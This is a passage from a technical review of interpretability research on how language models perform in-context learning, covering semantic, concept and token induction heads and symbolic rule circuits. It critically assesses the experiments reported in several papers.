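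*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from an intervention on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The relevant heads attended to "Sally" partly because of features that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed these features in the keys of a selected group of heads, roughly 3–10% of the total, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The model therefore relied on a representation of meaning even for what looks like literal repetition.

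In a similar prompt about an Aunt Mary Sue, a match on "Mary" and a match between aunt-or-uncle features contributed separately to the attention score, so literal and semantic matching can work at the same time. But the intervention changed many heads at once, so it does not show that any single head is responsible. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy a word's meaning from heads that copy its tokens.

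### How far do the examples support the hypothesis?

The three heads make it plausible that fuzzy induction exists, but they cannot show how common it is. Olsson and colleagues call them anecdotal examples and chose them because they showed the behaviours of interest. The model has 1,600 attention heads, and the paper does not report what share of its induction heads translate or match categories.

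The researchers also did not ablate any heads in their large models, so the translation head may attend to the right words while other components contribute more to the model's predictions. Their reason was that the computation needed for a complete set of ablations grows with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{1.33}$, because a larger model has more heads and each test takes more computation. By that rule, the full set would take about 10,000 times as much computation for the 13-billion-parameter model as for one with 13 million. Testing only the three example heads would have taken far less.

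Later papers describe this evidence similarly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the evidence for large models "primarily behavioral". *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), which reports ablations in larger models, describes the earlier study of pattern matching as qualitative.

Olsson and colleagues were cautious themselves. They graded the three examples as evidence of "plausibility" only, both for the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models and for the claim that they account for most of it. Their grades for all of their evidence combined were higher:

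| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The correlational evidence for large models is mainly that induction heads and in-context learning emerge at about the same time. Olsson and colleagues had only 14 snapshots of the 40-layer model during training, so they could not establish this timing precisely. They also note that other heads that depend on composition may form in the same period. Large models have room for many more of these heads, which above some size could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

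### Semantic induction heads

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, studied a different kind of abstraction. They use the term "semantic induction head" for a head that attends to one word and promotes a different word related to it. Suppose a text mentions "a nice pen for writing" and later continues "The pen is". One such head might attend to "pen" and promote its modifier, "nice". Another might attend to "pen" and promote "writing", which is what the pen is for.

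This is not fuzzy matching in the sense of Olsson and colleagues, because the head attends to one word and promotes another that is related but not similar, as with "pen" and "nice". Ren and colleagues' test also does not require the current token to resemble what came before the attended word, though that match is the defining step of induction. A head could therefore pass the test without performing an induction lookup.

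The researchers examined InternLM2-1.8B, an open language model with 24 layers of 16 heads each, on 1,000 paragraphs with annotated relations. They tested three grammatical relations: subject and verb, verb and object, and modifier and modified word. They also tested seven relations from knowledge graphs, which record facts as links between entities: part of, compared with, used for, feature of, type of, used to evaluate, and joined with.

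Their relation index measures how strongly a head promotes the second word of a pair when it attends to the first. For each later position $j$, the calculation has two steps:

1. The first word must receive the head's highest attention, at more than 2.2 times the level of any other position. Otherwise, the researchers skip the case.
2. They convert the output of the OV circuit into a probability $p_k$ for each distinct token $k$ that has appeared so far. They subtract the average $\bar p$ of these probabilities, set negative values to zero, and calculate the second word's share of what remains:

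$$a = \frac{\max(0,\; p_{\text{second}} - \bar p)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; p_k - \bar p)}$$

The index is the average of $a$ over all qualifying pairs and later positions. An index of 1 would mean that the second word was the only token already in the text to receive an above-average probability.

The highest-scoring heads reached an index of about 0.3 for subjects and objects, and somewhat lower values for modifiers. The index stayed below 0.1 when the researchers replaced the second word of every pair with the tenth token of the text. About ten heads stood out for objects, while the subject relation was spread over more heads. Each knowledge-graph relation had between 5 and 15 prominent heads, some of which also scored highly for the reverse relation.

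The knowledge-graph results are harder to interpret. Many entities span several tokens, so Ren and colleagues replaced each entity with a capital letter, turning "a CRF model for Event Detection" into "a B for C". They also removed the most frequent function words. But the model reads from left to right, so its vector at B cannot contain information about which letter will follow. A head that reads only from B could still score well if it promotes capital letters in general, because the index compares C only with tokens already in the text. The comparison with the tenth token might have exposed such a bias, but it appears only for the grammatical relations.

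The paper's formula applies the OV circuit to the vector at the current position, $x_j$, but a head's output comes from the positions it attends to. $x_j$ could already contain information about both letters. Unless the formula is a notational slip, a high index does not show what the head writes when it attends to the first word.

### When do these heads appear?

To compare the heads with in-context learning, Ren and colleagues trained a separate model from scratch, with 20 layers of 16 heads, and saved it every 200 steps. They distinguished three levels of in-context learning:

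- **Loss reduction** means predicting later tokens better than earlier ones. It improved from the start of training.
- **Format compliance** means answering in the form that the examples use, such as with a number, even if the answer is wrong. It emerged after about 400 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens.
- **Pattern discovery** means giving the right answer. It emerged after roughly 1,000 to 2,000 steps, from around 4 billion tokens, with harder tasks taking longer.

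The tasks included labelling pairs of words by category, much like the four-template task of Olsson and colleagues, and judging whether two words had a given relation. In the relation tasks, the false examples always paired an animal with a month, so a model could succeed by spotting those categories without understanding the relation. Pattern discovery was also incomplete, since even the fully trained InternLM2-1.8B made errors on the category tasks when given 100 examples.

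The relation index of some heads rose from the beginning of training, as the loss fell. For other heads, it began to rise after about 1,000 or 2,000 steps, when pattern discovery emerged. Some copying scores rose from step 200, and others started to fall around step 1,000. Ren and colleagues suggest that copying helps a model pick up the format but can lead to wrong answers when the task requires finding a pattern.

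They infer from this timing that semantic induction heads play a crucial role in in-context learning. The evidence shows only a correlation, since they did not ablate the heads or prevent them from forming, and many other abilities develop during the same period. They also plotted a sample of heads chosen because their index increased, which makes a match in timing easier to find. The increases were modest, with values reaching about 0.16 for subjects and 0.10 for objects and modifiers. For this analysis, they dropped the requirement that the first word receive 2.2 times as much attention as any other, because few heads met it early in training.

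## Do separate heads copy a word's meaning and its spelling?

Token-by-token copying cannot explain translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. For instance, a model may split "potatoes" into "pot" and "atoes", while the French "pommes de terre" takes four tokens. No French token corresponds to "pot", so a head that copies one token at a time has nothing suitable to copy. A head could avoid this problem by copying a representation of the whole word, which later layers would spell out in the right language.

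*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, by Sheridan Feucht, Eric Todd, Byron Wallace and David Bau, presents evidence for heads that copy a word's meaning. The researchers call these concept induction heads, or concept heads, and contrast them with token induction heads, which copy the next token verbatim. The "dual route" comes from a psychological theory that readers can either convert letters into sounds or go directly from a printed word to its meaning. After a brain injury, one patient could still reach the meanings of words but could not read their letters, so he read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

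The researchers looked for two similar routes in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, four language models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

### Finding heads that copy whole words

A model that splits "waxwing", the name of a bird, into "w", "ax" and "wing" must combine the three tokens before it can represent the bird. Earlier studies found that models usually store this combined information at the word's last token, the first position that can draw on the whole word. A head that copies the combined information should help predict the word's later tokens as well as its first. The researchers therefore measured how much each head raises the probability of the second token.

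For "waxwing", the test works as follows:

1. The clean prompt contains a string of random tokens, then "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens again, and finally "w".
2. The corrupted prompt has different random tokens before the line break, so "waxwing" never appears there. The second half is unchanged.
3. The researchers take one head's output from the clean run, at the last random token before the final "w", and insert it at the same position in the corrupted run.
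4. They measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after the final "w".

The concept-copying score of a head $h$ is the average rise over a set $C$ of 1,024 names and phrases, where $c_2$ is the second token of each:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted run with } h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted run})\Big]$$

Suppose that patching a head raises the probability of "ax" from 0.0010 to 0.0021. "Waxwing" then contributes 0.0011 to the average for that head.

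A token induction head should score poorly. At the last random token, it attends to the earlier "w" and promotes "w", which the prompt already supplies. To raise the probability of "ax", a head's output there must contain information about the rest of the word. A later head must then move that information one position to the right, where the model predicts "ax".

The token-copying score uses the same procedure with random tokens in place of the word, and measures how much the probability of the first random token rises. Random tokens have no joint meaning, so only verbatim copying helps predict them. The researchers did not use the first token of real words for either score because both kinds of heads could promote it.

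Single heads have small effects. The highest concept-copying score in Llama-2-7b is 0.0011, for head 14.1 (layer 14, head 1), and the next highest is about a tenth of that. Most of the evidence for concept heads therefore comes from experiments that change many heads at once.

The two scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b, so few heads rank high on both. Concept heads clustered in the early-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers.

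A head might also make the second token more likely because it copies several tokens in a row, whatever they mean. To check this, the researchers measured the effect on the second token in sequences of random tokens. The largest effects were at least three times smaller than those for real names and phrases. This makes that explanation unlikely but does not prove that the heads carry a word's full meaning, since knowing only that the next word is some kind of bird might also make "ax" more likely after "w".

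### Where each kind of head attends

Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to repeat the word, its token heads attend to "window", while its concept heads attend to "ane", the last token, where information about the whole word should be available.

The researchers measured this difference with two attention scores. The next-token matching score is a version of the prefix-matching score. The last-token matching score measures attention to the last token of the upcoming word. For both, they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position and rescaled the products to sum to 1. This discounts attention to uninformative tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text.

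In Llama-2-7b, token-copying scores correlated with next-token matching at 0.63, and concept-copying scores correlated with last-token matching at 0.44. Attention therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in token-copying scores but only 19% of the variation in concept-copying scores. Both correlations were statistically significant in all four models. Concept heads thus typically attend to the ends of words, but this doesn't reliably identify them. The link may be weaker for concept heads partly because their attention can spread over a word. For example, "window" and "p" may already be enough for the model to recognise "windowpane".

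### Removing one kind of head

To test what the model needs each kind of head for, the researchers wrote prompts with a numbered list of ten words, followed by a list of their translations. The last translation is missing, and the model has to supply it. They used five languages, always translating into English, and made similar lists for synonyms, antonyms and capitalisation. In two other tasks, the second list repeats the first, which contains either English words or nonsense strings of random tokens.

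They then ablated the highest-ranked heads of one kind, replacing their outputs at every position with averages over ordinary text. Each task had 1,024 prompts, and an answer counted as correct if its first token was right. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Large drop | Little change |
| Copying nonsense | Little change | Large drop |
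| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalisation | Little change | Little change |

Each ablation disrupts tasks that the other leaves intact, so general damage to the model cannot explain the results. The model can still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either kind of head can do this. If so, ablating both kinds together should disrupt it.

The drop in translation does not by itself show that concept heads carry meaning. Removing function-vector (FV) heads, whose output conveys which task the examples demonstrate, caused a similar drop. Without this task information, a model will fail to translate a word even if it has the word's meaning.

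Removing token heads also changed how models copied whole sentences. Given the same sentence twice and prompted to write it again, the intact Llama-2-7b repeated it exactly. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased it, changing the ending "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb" to "borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light". In a similar test, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a single line that does the same thing.

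These examples are few, and the researchers chose the number of heads that showed the effect best. The models also did not always preserve the meaning. In OLMo-2-7b's version, the writer rereads the poet's lines, whereas the original is about the writer's comments on those lines. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8b wrote a program equivalent to the original loop. When asked to repeat a whole list of English words, Llama-2-7b instead wrote sentences containing some of them, while OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of the words.

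### Changing the word or the language

The strongest evidence that concept heads carry meaning comes from patching between translation prompts. In one example on the project page for *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Llama-2-7b translates "niño", the Spanish for "child", into Italian. The researchers saved the outputs of the top concept heads at the end of this prompt and inserted them into a run where the model was translating another word from Japanese into Chinese, repeating this for each token the model generated. The model produced the Chinese word for "child".

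The patch changed the word but not the language. If the heads had carried the spelling of the Italian answer, the model should have produced "bambino".

The patch had the strongest effect with 80 heads, about 8% of the model's 1,024. Feucht (2026) reports in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* that the model then gave the inserted word in Chinese almost 40% of the time, close to its normal accuracy in translating from Japanese to Chinese.

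The result does not show whether the copied representation is neutral between languages. A representation close to the English word could have the same effect if later layers translate it from English. Some research on multilingual models suggests that their internal concepts are closer to English than to other languages.

The researchers instead patched FV head outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one. The model still translated the German word, but into English rather than Russian. Concept heads thus appear to supply the word in the answer, while FV heads supply its language.

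This contrast is not clear-cut. Patching FV heads from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt into the Japanese-to-Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian. English dominates the training data, so a model may switch to English more readily than to other languages. Concept patching also worked least well on the French–English and German–Russian prompts, where FV patching worked best, so the clearest results for the two kinds of heads come from different languages.

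The two sets also overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also has the highest FV score, by a large margin. In Llama-2-7b, this is head 14.1. Across all heads, the two scores have a weak positive correlation.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found a related division in the translation of whole sentences. They gave models five example translations and corrupted them in one of two ways. One version used correct translations in a mixture of languages, which removed information about the target language. The other used random sentences in the target language, which did not match the originals in meaning. Patching from clean prompts then identified "language heads" and "translation heads".

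The two sets of heads were mostly separate. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of each had a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets) of 0.13. For sets of equal size, this means they shared about 23% of their heads, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

Lasnier and colleagues tested these heads by averaging each head's output over many prompts, then adding the averages to the model's internal activations while it processed a new sentence without instructions. With averages from about 1% of heads from each set, the model translated about as well as it did when told which language to translate into. The averages from translation heads also worked across language pairs.

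However, these translation heads may not correspond to concept heads. An average over many sentences can convey that the output should mean the same as the input, but not the meaning of the particular sentence being translated, so in that respect these heads resemble FV heads. The experiment supports separating language from other parts of the task, but it does not test whether particular heads carry a word's meaning.

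### How separate are the two routes?

The separation was clearest in the Llama models. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers have no firm explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of heads may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads reduced accuracy on nonsense copying, and in Llama-3-8b, capitalisation seemed to depend on both kinds of heads.

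In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads affected the translation of single-token French words less than that of multi-token ones. The researchers suggest that token heads may help with meaning when each word is one token. In that case, the next token is also the end of the word, so both kinds of heads attend to the same place.

Some heads do both kinds of copying. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token-copying score, but it also attends to the ends of words. Head 13.23 is a concept head that gives some attention to next tokens. The researchers suggest that such heads may copy whatever comes next, whether a token or a whole word.

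Concept heads may develop from token-copying heads. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, but this pattern was not clear in Pythia-6.9b.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested how much the development of such heads depends on verbatim copying. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters, and whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens repeated an earlier pair in the text, they excluded its second token from the loss. This excluded 31.7% of tokens and removed most of the incentive to learn ordinary induction. At the end of training, the model was 66% less accurate at repeating random tokens than a normally trained model.

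Şahin and colleagues nonetheless found similar concept-copying scores in the two models. Concept heads therefore do not seem to need strong verbatim copying to develop first. Some dependence is still possible, because the altered model could still copy to a degree. The rule also left some incentive to copy words. When a word reappears in a new context, its first token still counts towards the loss, and a concept head could help to predict it. The similar scores also don't show that the two models rely on their concept heads to the same extent.

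An independent group, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), applied the distinction to pronouns in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. They used short texts in which a technician is "he" and a customer is "she", and the model then has to supply a pronoun for the technician. It could retrieve the pronoun that belongs with "technician", which the researchers treated as concept copying, or repeat the most recent pronoun, which they treated as token copying.

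To find the heads for each route, they patched between versions of a text with the sentences in different orders. Removing the top concept heads had a large effect in some models:

| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 94% | 16% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 80% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 88% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 98% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 98% | 86% |
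| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 100% | 96% |

Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by at most 7 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing random heads had as much effect as removing the selected ones, so the researchers found no localised concept route there. Token copying was generally spread across more heads. In OLMo-2-1B, the researchers had to remove 72 heads to lower accuracy on token-copying prompts from 80% to 44%. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing one token head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which suggests that the two routes can compete.

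This work supports the idea of separate routes, but it is not a direct replication. The pronouns are all single tokens, so the test based on a word's second token cannot be used. "Concept" means the link between a person and a pronoun, not the meaning of a word. Because the correct pronoun is the same in both versions of a text, patching mainly detects how a head responds to sentence order. Trinley and colleagues used only 50 texts to find the heads and another 50 to test them.

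### Word analogies

If concept heads extract meaning, their OV circuits should separate it from the other information in a word's vector, such as its first letter. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) tests this with the well-known method of adding and subtracting word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Greece" from the one for "Athens" should leave something like "capital of", and adding "China" should then give "Beijing".

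They summed the OV matrices of the 80 top concept heads in Llama-2-7b:

$$L = \sum_{h \in C_{80}} W_O^h W_V^h$$

Multiplying a position's vector by $L$ gives roughly what the concept heads would write if they all attended to that position. The researchers call this matrix a concept lens, and the earlier study used it to inspect single words. Applied to the last token of "cardinals", the lens brings out words related to birds, baseball or the Catholic Church, depending on the context. A token lens is the same sum taken over the top token heads.

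For the analogies, Feucht and colleagues placed each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and took the vector at the word's last token from one of the model's layers. They then computed

$$L\,x_{\text{Athens}} - L\,x_{\text{Greece}} + L\,x_{\text{China}}$$

and checked whether $L\,x_{\text{Beijing}}$ was the nearest of all the words in the task. On capital cities, the concept lens was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for untransformed vectors. This equals the model's own accuracy when it sees five examples and has to complete a new one.

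The concept lens also did best on family terms, such as "uncle" and "aunt". The token lens did better on changes in spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Both could turn singular nouns into plurals, but only the token lens could change verbs from forms like "search" to "searches". The added "s" on a verb reflects grammatical agreement more than meaning, so this difference fits the proposed roles.

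For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens did better than the sum of all the model's OV matrices. The method cannot work for opposites, because the step from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the step back, and $a - b = b - a$ only when $a = b$. It also works poorly for tasks in which many words share an answer, such as finding a word's first letter, because subtraction cannot map many words to one.

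Neither lens isolates a subspace in the strict sense, although the title refers to "subspaces". Each head's OV matrix covers at most 128 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, but the sum of the matrices from 80 heads covers all of them. Keeping only the 256 strongest dimensions left accuracy about the same, so the useful information seems to occupy a much smaller part of the space. Lower-dimensional versions did not work better, and Feucht later acknowledged that the lens does not project onto a true subspace.

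These results support the claim that concept heads write information about meaning, at least in Llama-2-7b, the only model tested. They do not show that the model completes analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. The researchers did the arithmetic outside the model, and the model could reach equal accuracy on capital cities by a different method.

### Does copying by meaning require matching by meaning?

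The experiments on concept heads mostly test what the OV circuit copies, not whether the QK circuit can attend to a relevant earlier word when there is no identical one.

In the concept-copying test, exact matching is enough to find "waxwing" because the random tokens before the word appear again, in the same order, before the final "w". Both word lists are numbered, so a head can find the tenth French word by matching the number 10, then copy its meaning. In the language-swap experiments, the word to translate always appears at the same place in the prompt, so a model could locate it without comparing meanings.

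The translation head that Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 is better evidence for matching by meaning, since the sentences in that example had no numbering to follow. The paraphrases from models without token heads also hint at this, because a model that has changed the wording must keep its place in the original even though the recent words no longer match exactly. But the researchers did not test which heads do this.

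Concept heads also need more than the standard two-head circuit to find the end of a word. A previous-token head would copy the last random token only as far as "w", but a concept head attends to "wing", two positions later. The copying and attention scores don't show whether another component carries information about what came before the word to its last token or the concept head finds that token in another way.

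Context can also determine which of several identical words a head selects. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, studied texts that name one country twice. In one example, Mary will study either philosophy, in France or Spain, or mathematics, in Germany or France. The next sentence lists the countries again and stops after "Germany or". Most of the tested models above about 400 million parameters continue with "France", although the list already contains it.

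The researchers first checked whether the two mentions of "France" carry different information. In a similar text about physics and maths, they patched the vector for one mention into a later, ambiguous "France". This made the model more likely to continue with the subject linked to that mention. The vectors for identical tokens can thus contain different contextual information, which an induction head's QK circuit could use.

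They then looked at nine induction heads in Llama-2-7b, using the rankings from the dual-route study. At the point where the model must supply the missing country, these heads attended strongly to the "France" that follows "Germany or". The heads did not do this when the earlier sentence only listed the countries and repeated one.

The attention was much weaker when the earlier sentence had "France or Germany" instead of "Germany or France", although the two mean the same thing. This suggests that the heads compare several preceding tokens, as in partial-context matching, and do not rely only on meaning. Boguraev and colleagues recorded where these heads attend but did not intervene on them, so the attention patterns do not establish how much the heads contribute to the answer.

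## Can heads carry over a rule instead of a word?

Copying a word or its meaning helps only when the text already contains the answer in some form. In "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the next answer in the pattern is 7, which does not appear earlier. A model has to infer from the examples that each answer is one too high, then apply this rule to a new sum.

Researchers have traced two circuits that carry rules from examples to new cases. One continues patterns of repetition among random tokens, and the other performs the faulty addition.

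### Patterns of random tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task that psychologists had devised to test whether infants can learn abstract rules. Each example contains three items and follows one of two rules. Under ABA, the last item repeats the first, and under ABB, it repeats the second. A typical prompt gives two complete examples and an unfinished one:

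```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The answer is "ks". The researchers drew the tokens at random and never used the same token in two examples, so associations between particular words don't help. Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each, answered correctly 95% of the time.

Exact induction fails on this prompt, because "ks" never follows an earlier "^".

Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads solve the task in sequence:

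1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work out the role of the last item in each example. At the second "iac", such a head matches the token with the first "iac". The value it copies from there encodes that item's place in the example and not the token itself. The residual stream at the second "iac" now marks it as a repeat of the first item, a role that the researchers call A. In an ABB example, the head would attend to the middle item and assign role B.
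2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict which role comes next. At the final "^", they attend to the last items of the complete examples, "iac" and "ptest", and copy role A.
3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, turn the role back into a token. They use role A as a query, match it with "ks", which has that role in the unfinished example, and copy "ks" to the output.

Retrieval works only if the model has already linked "ks" to role A. Yang and colleagues assume it has, citing earlier research on how language models link an entity to its attributes, but they did not test this step.

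The researchers describe the roles as abstract variables, like the letters in algebra. In this task, though, role A always belongs to the first item of an example, so a pointer to that position would work just as well. A follow-up study of the same circuit, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026), describes the task as "essentially a 3-column table with a copy operation".

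### Separating a token from its role

Changing the rule in an ordinary prompt also changes the answer, so a head that responds to the change could be tracking either one. Yang and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts in which only one of the two differs:

| Prompt | Examples | Unfinished example | Answer | Role of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks | A |
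| Role changed | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks | B |
| Token changed | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe | A |

They saved a head's output from one of the changed prompts and patched it into the original. If the output comes from the prompt with the changed role, a head that carries a token should have no effect, because "ks" is the answer to both prompts. A head that carries a role should give the original prompt role B and shift the model towards "ixe". If the output comes from the prompt with the changed token, a head that carries a token should shift the answer to "ixe", and a head that carries a role should have no effect.

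A head's causal mediation score measures this shift:

$$s = \big(\ell'_{\text{ixe}} - \ell'_{\text{ks}}\big) - \big(\ell_{\text{ixe}} - \ell_{\text{ks}}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a logit in the original run and $\ell'$ is the same logit after patching. If "ks" leads by 6 before the patch and by 5.5 after it, the score is 0.5.

The effects appeared where the three-stage account predicts. Patching roles had its effect in early layers at the last items of the examples and in middle layers at the final separator. Patching tokens at the final separator had its effect in later layers. In each case, a small share of the model's 5,120 heads scored higher than chance would explain.

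The attention patterns also fit these roles. On average, symbol abstraction heads attended from the last item of an example to its earlier copy, symbolic induction heads attended to the last items of the examples, and retrieval heads attended to the token that was about to appear. The first two patterns were sharper for the second example than for the first.

Yang and colleagues then removed heads cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For each of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get this effect, so the model needs the high-scoring heads.

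### How abstract are the roles?

If a head encodes only a role, its outputs should be similar for any two prompts that share the role, whatever their tokens. If it encodes a token, its outputs should be similar only when the token is the same. Yang and colleagues calculated the similarities that each hypothesis predicts and correlated them with the measured ones:

| Output of | Correlation with role | Correlation with token |
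|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads mostly follow the role, but the full similarity patterns for both groups retain traces of the token. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably implements only an approximation of the three stages. They later trained a linear classifier to identify the role from the heads' outputs, and it was right more than 98% of the time on prompts with entirely different tokens. The outputs therefore contain a version of the role that does not depend on the tokens, as well as some information about the tokens.

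Two measurements fit the proposed mechanism less neatly. The keys of symbol abstraction heads correlated more strongly with roles (0.62) than with tokens (0.22), although these heads should compare tokens. Symbolic induction heads seem to attend to the same position in earlier examples and copy the role there, whereas an exact counterpart of ordinary induction would find earlier places where the preceding item had the same role. The researchers tested this with four-item rules, such as AABA and ABCB, in which an item's position and the preceding item's role can vary separately. The heads' queries and keys correlated with position at 0.63 and 0.73, but with the preceding role at only 0.33 and 0.29.

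Wessel tested how much the rule signal depends on particular tokens by patching the outputs of symbolic induction heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. In Llama 3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on ABA from about 60% to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared any tokens. Patches from prompts with different tokens had 69% of the effect of same-token patches in Gemma 2-2B, and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. The signal is thus close to fully abstract in Llama and partly tied to specific tokens in the other two models.

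### Are these ordinary induction heads?

Across all heads in Llama-3.1 70B, Yang and colleagues found that symbolic induction scores correlated weakly with prefix-matching scores (0.11) but strongly with function-vector (FV) scores (0.86), which measure how much a head's output conveys the demonstrated task. The first version of the paper reported 0.13 and 0.82. The researchers conclude that symbolic induction heads are separate from ordinary induction heads and essentially the same as FV heads.

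The low correlation makes it unlikely that symbolic induction is a side effect of exact matching in the same heads, though a few of the thousands of heads could still score highly on both measures. The high correlation is partly expected, because Yang and colleagues calculated both scores from ABA and ABB prompts, and both measure how patching a head at the final separator changes the answer. It shows that the two methods find the same heads on this task, but not that these heads convey other tasks, such as naming a country's capital.

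The correlations also depend on where the function-vector scores are calculated. At the last item of each example, the scores correlated with symbol abstraction (0.47) but hardly at all with symbolic induction (0.06). The researchers suggest that symbol abstraction heads extract the rule from each example and that symbolic induction heads combine the results.

### Do the stages depend on each other?

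Yang and colleagues identified each group of heads separately, so their results don't show whether the later heads use what the earlier ones write. Wessel tested one of these links in Gemma 2-2B by giving the model the rule directly. Wessel averaged the outputs of important heads over prompts with ten examples, summed these averages into one vector per rule, and multiplied it by 25. Wessel then added this vector to the residual stream at the last position of a prompt with no examples, such as "ks^ixe^".

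With the ABA vector, the share of answers that followed ABA rose from 1% to 86%. Removing nine retrieval heads reduced it to 13%, while removing seven symbolic induction heads reduced it only to 65%. With the ABB vector, removing the symbolic induction heads made no difference. The vector can therefore replace most of what the symbolic induction heads contribute, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a token. A random vector of the same size left accuracy at 0.5%, so the improvement depended on the vector's content.

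The three groups of heads also appear in other models. Yang and colleagues examined 13 models from four families, and all except the GPT-2 models reached nearly perfect accuracy with ten examples. The accurate models had all three groups, while the GPT-2 models had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

Two harder tasks showed the same order of stages in Llama-3.1 70B. One used letter strings, where "i j k" becomes "i j l" and "w x y" should become "w x z". The other used synonyms and antonyms. However, heads that mattered more for synonyms tended to matter less for antonyms (their symbolic induction scores had a correlation of −0.63). In the letter task, retrieval alone cannot produce the answer, because "z" is not in the unfinished example. MLPs had most of their effect after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first retrieves "y" and then moves one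 letter forward.

### What happens in models trained from scratch?

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated why such heads form. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, on prompts containing one complete example followed by an unfinished one. For instance, "iac ilege ilege ks ixe" should continue with "ixe".

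The models developed the first stage. Three heads in an early layer attended from the last item of the example to its earlier copy, and their outputs were similar for prompts with the same rule, even when the tokens differed. Patching these outputs from prompts with one rule into prompts with another shifted the answers as expected.

Li and Webb found that the models' residual stream at the last position holds both candidate answers in separate subspaces, one for each role. A rotation that depends on the rule then moves the correct candidate into the subspace that determines the output. The models did not develop symbolic induction or retrieval heads.

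A simplified version shows how this can work. Let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be matrices that place a token's embedding in the subspaces for roles A and B. In early layers, the residual stream contains

$$x = U_A\, e_{\text{ks}} + U_B\, e_{\text{ixe}}$$

Suppose the output layer reads only the B subspace. Under ABB, the model can leave $x$ alone and predict "ixe". Under ABA, later layers turn the vector by 90 degrees, so that the content of the A subspace moves into the B subspace:

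$$Rx = U_B\, e_{\text{ks}} - U_A\, e_{\text{ixe}}$$

The output layer now reads "ks" from the residual stream, so no head has to retrieve it from the unfinished example.

The evidence for this rotation comes from observing the model's internal vectors. Li and Webb trained classifiers on prompts with one rule and tested them on prompts with the other. The classifiers always identified a token's role up to layer 4 and the correct answer from layer 7 on, with a gradual change in between. When plotted, the vectors also followed an arc from layer to layer. Li and Webb did not intervene on the rotation itself, so another operation could produce the same change.

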